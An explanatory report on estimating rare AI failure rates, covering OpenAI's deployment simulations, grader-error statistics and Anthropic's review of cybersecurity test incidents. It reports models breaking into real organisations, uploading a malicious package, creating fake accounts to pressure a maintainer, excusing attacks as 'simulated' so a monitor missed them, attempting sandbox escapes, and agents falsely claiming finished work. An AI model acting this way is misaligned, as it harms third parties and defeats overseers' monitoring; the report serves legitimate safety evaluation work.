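To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran the simulation with GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. This removed any mismatch in users' questions, so the remaining errors must have come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Those differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was its software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and says it has fixed this.

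Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 sessions with OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original code and records of past tool responses. That is good evidence that the simulations were realistic, though another model might detect differences this one missed.

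### Behaviours too rare to find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. This threshold follows from the sample size of 700,000 replies. A behaviour that occurs in one in 35,000 replies (0.00286%) would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and by the Poisson formula it has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance that any of them was this common but appeared fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

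The audit found no new behaviour. The conclusion drawn from this assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and calculator hacking was unusually common in that model. The audit could miss a subtler behaviour even if it appeared hundreds of times.

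Even if an audit were perfect, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which such failures are more likely and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, which is an alternative to extrapolating from the tail.

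### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, contributed by people who received free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had recent models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

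Forecasts based on WildChat were surprisingly accurate given how old and simple its conversations are. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The WildChat forecasts still reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, and 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of at most about 11.

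The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours the researchers associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. An outside group could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a new chatbot produces hateful content, but not how often a coding agent deletes the wrong files.

Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect misalignment. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for these categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise from the answer alone.

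### Grader error

Comparing forecasts with production rates can't reveal every mistake the grader makes, because both depend on the same grader. If it wrongly flags violent scenes in thrillers as threats, it will do so before and after the release, so the two rates could agree perfectly even though both are far too high.

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies it does not flag. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are real failures, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

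| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 9 |
| Acceptable replies | 99,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 109 |

The grader wrongly flags only one in every thousand acceptable replies, but just 9 of its 109 flags are correct. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would estimate a failure rate 11 times too high.

A standard correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed for imperfect medical tests, can remove this bias. If *π* is the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of replies that the grader flags is

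*f* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*)

The first term is the real failures that it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *π* gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*:

*π* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.0001, the correct rate of 10 per 100,000.

The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. In the next table, the 109 flags and the sensitivity stay the same, but the developer's assumed specificity varies.

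| Assumed specificity | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −1 |
| 99.90% | 10 |
| 99.91% | 21 |
| 99.95% | 66 |
| 100% | 121 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point doubles the estimate or makes it negative. The sensitivity matters much less. If the developer assumed 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 10 to about 11.

To measure the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) to within 10% of its value, reviewers would have to label about 384,000 acceptable replies, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the failure rate itself.

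Chance adds further error even if both numbers are known exactly. The count of 109 has a margin of about ±20, so the corrected estimate is 10 ± 23. Narrowing that margin to ±5 would take about 2.1 million replies, compared with about 150,000 with a perfect grader.

Having people check the flagged replies usually takes less work. In the example, they would read 109 replies, confirm 9 failures, and divide 9 by the sensitivity of 90% to estimate 10 failures in total. They would not need to know the specificity, but they would still need the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the one missed failure is among almost 99,900 unflagged replies. The developer could insert known failures to see how many the grader catches, but real failures may be harder to recognise.

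False alarms also distort comparisons between models. If a new model halved the true failure rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the number of flags would fall by only about 4%, from 109 to about 104. A constant reporting probability cancels in the ratio of two rates, but a constant number of false alarms cancels only in their difference. Dividing the difference in flags by *s* + *c* − 1 gives the correct fall of 5 per 100,000, provided that the grader is equally accurate on both models.

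OpenAI's graders must be more specific than the one in the example, at least for rare categories. They flagged GPT-5.4's replies for unsafe help with self-harm at a rate of only 3.7 per 100,000, so even if every flag were a false alarm, the specificity would be about 99.996%. But the flags could still be all false alarms, all real failures, or any mix of the two. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders and that accurate rates depend on them.

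### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for a much rarer and more serious kind of failure. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had done anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. These six runs formed three incidents, because Claude attacked the same company in four of them.

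All of these runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

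Anthropic then discovered that the first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and reported in September that it had found no further case of similar or greater severity.

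The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, and deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Runs with a failure | Runs or transcripts in total | Ratio |
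|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 9 | 43 AISI runs with internet access | 1 in 5 |

The first two ratios differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although the behaviour is the same and the number of failures barely changed. The wider search mostly added transcripts in which this failure could not have happened. Many were also much shorter than the incident runs, which each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

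The ratio of one in 23,500 is closer to a failure rate, but it is still too low for runs in which Claude had an open internet connection and an exercise it couldn't solve. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because it thought Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but it hasn't published how many had an open connection. In at least three of the four incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into its intended target. If only 600 of the runs met both conditions, six failures would be a rate of one in 100.

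AISI's runs come closest to counting only opportunities for failure. Nine of the 43 runs involved a failure, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% for the failure rate. But these failures fell into a broader category than unauthorised access, and all nine runs used one model without its usual safeguards. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, even in the worst case, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

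None of these ratios applies to ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

The number of independent events is also smaller than seven. The four runs against one company shared the same exercise and the same misleading name, so the effective number is about 2.6. A single outside partner built the environments for all seven runs, so a developer counting faults in the set-up might reasonably record one.

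OpenAI's monitors for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs, and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so these figures need similar care.

### How much the searches could have missed

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had run. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and a sample of 10% would have had about a 52% chance.

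The search of 481 million transcripts covered far more but had to rely on automation. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged even one in a thousand harmless transcripts, there would have been about 9,200 false alarms alongside the seven real cases.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of its sensitivity. If every incident had the same independent chance of being found, finding four out of four would show with 95% confidence only that this chance was above 47%. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it ran the search, so similar incidents may have been easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

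A grader can be especially poor at recognising a failure when the model gives an excuse for it in its reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its routine monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed this reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. For OpenAI's categories, however, access to the reasoning made forecasts slightly more accurate on average.

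Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR will have wide access to staff and to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review released in October, is based only on Anthropic's own risk report, so it doesn't provide an independent check of the incident counts.

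### Replaying and simulating the incidents

A developer can rerun a saved situation to see whether its outcome was typical. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was a real company. In its first report, Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better. It later reran the model from the same point, for up to ten actions each time, and the model backed down in only 5.5% of reruns. The original outcome was therefore much luckier than it first appeared, although the model might have stopped later in some of the other reruns.

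Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another organisation's system. Mythos 5 did this in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. If each model had 150 runs, the margins of error are about six to eight percentage points, so the gap between the two newer models could easily be chance, but their gap with Mythos 5 is far too large for that.

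An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models would cause such harm in real use. Multiplying 31% by the number of such tasks would give a failure rate only if the tasks were as provocative as the simulation.

Another problem is that whenever the models took a severely harmful action, they reasoned, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. A model that attacks only simulated companies would be harmless in practice, but Mythos 5 had used the same justification when it attacked real systems. In AISI's own simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating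 bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

### Milder behaviour before the incidents

Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour before the incidents became known. It had reported that one model described price-fixing as unethical but then justified it and fixed prices in a simulated business, and that another searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords. But Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that a model might attack real organisations. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

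Anthropic's later measurements allow a rough test of whether counting milder behaviour would have helped. The second column shows how often, late in training, a model used *biased reasoning*, meaning that it recognised a rule but argued its way around it. The third shows how often a model doing certain computer tasks excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. The last two columns come from simulations in which Anthropic tried to provoke serious misbehaviour.

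| Claude model | Mild biased reasoning | Reckless or dishonest acts excused as simulated | Severely harmful cybersecurity runs | Attempts to escape a restricted environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.089% | 21% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate of severe harm in the cybersecurity simulation, but it did not have the highest rate on either measure of milder behaviour. It had the lowest rate of mild biased reasoning. It also excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that they were simulated less often than Opus 5 did, although Opus 5 was much less likely to cause severe harm.

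Four models are too few for a firm conclusion. Their training tasks also differed, which could change the milder rates even if the models were equally inclined to misbehave. A narrower measure, counting only the relevant kind of reasoning, might work better. Among the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, 42% involved deciding that a test wouldn't check something, while only 0.5% involved claims that the situation wasn't real, which was the excuse that mattered in the cybersecurity incident.

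Anthropic has since added the impossible cybersecurity exercise to its standard pre-release checks. The exercise directly measures willingness to do serious harm in at least one situation where it is known to occur, so the measurement doesn't depend on a stable ratio between mild and severe misbehaviour.
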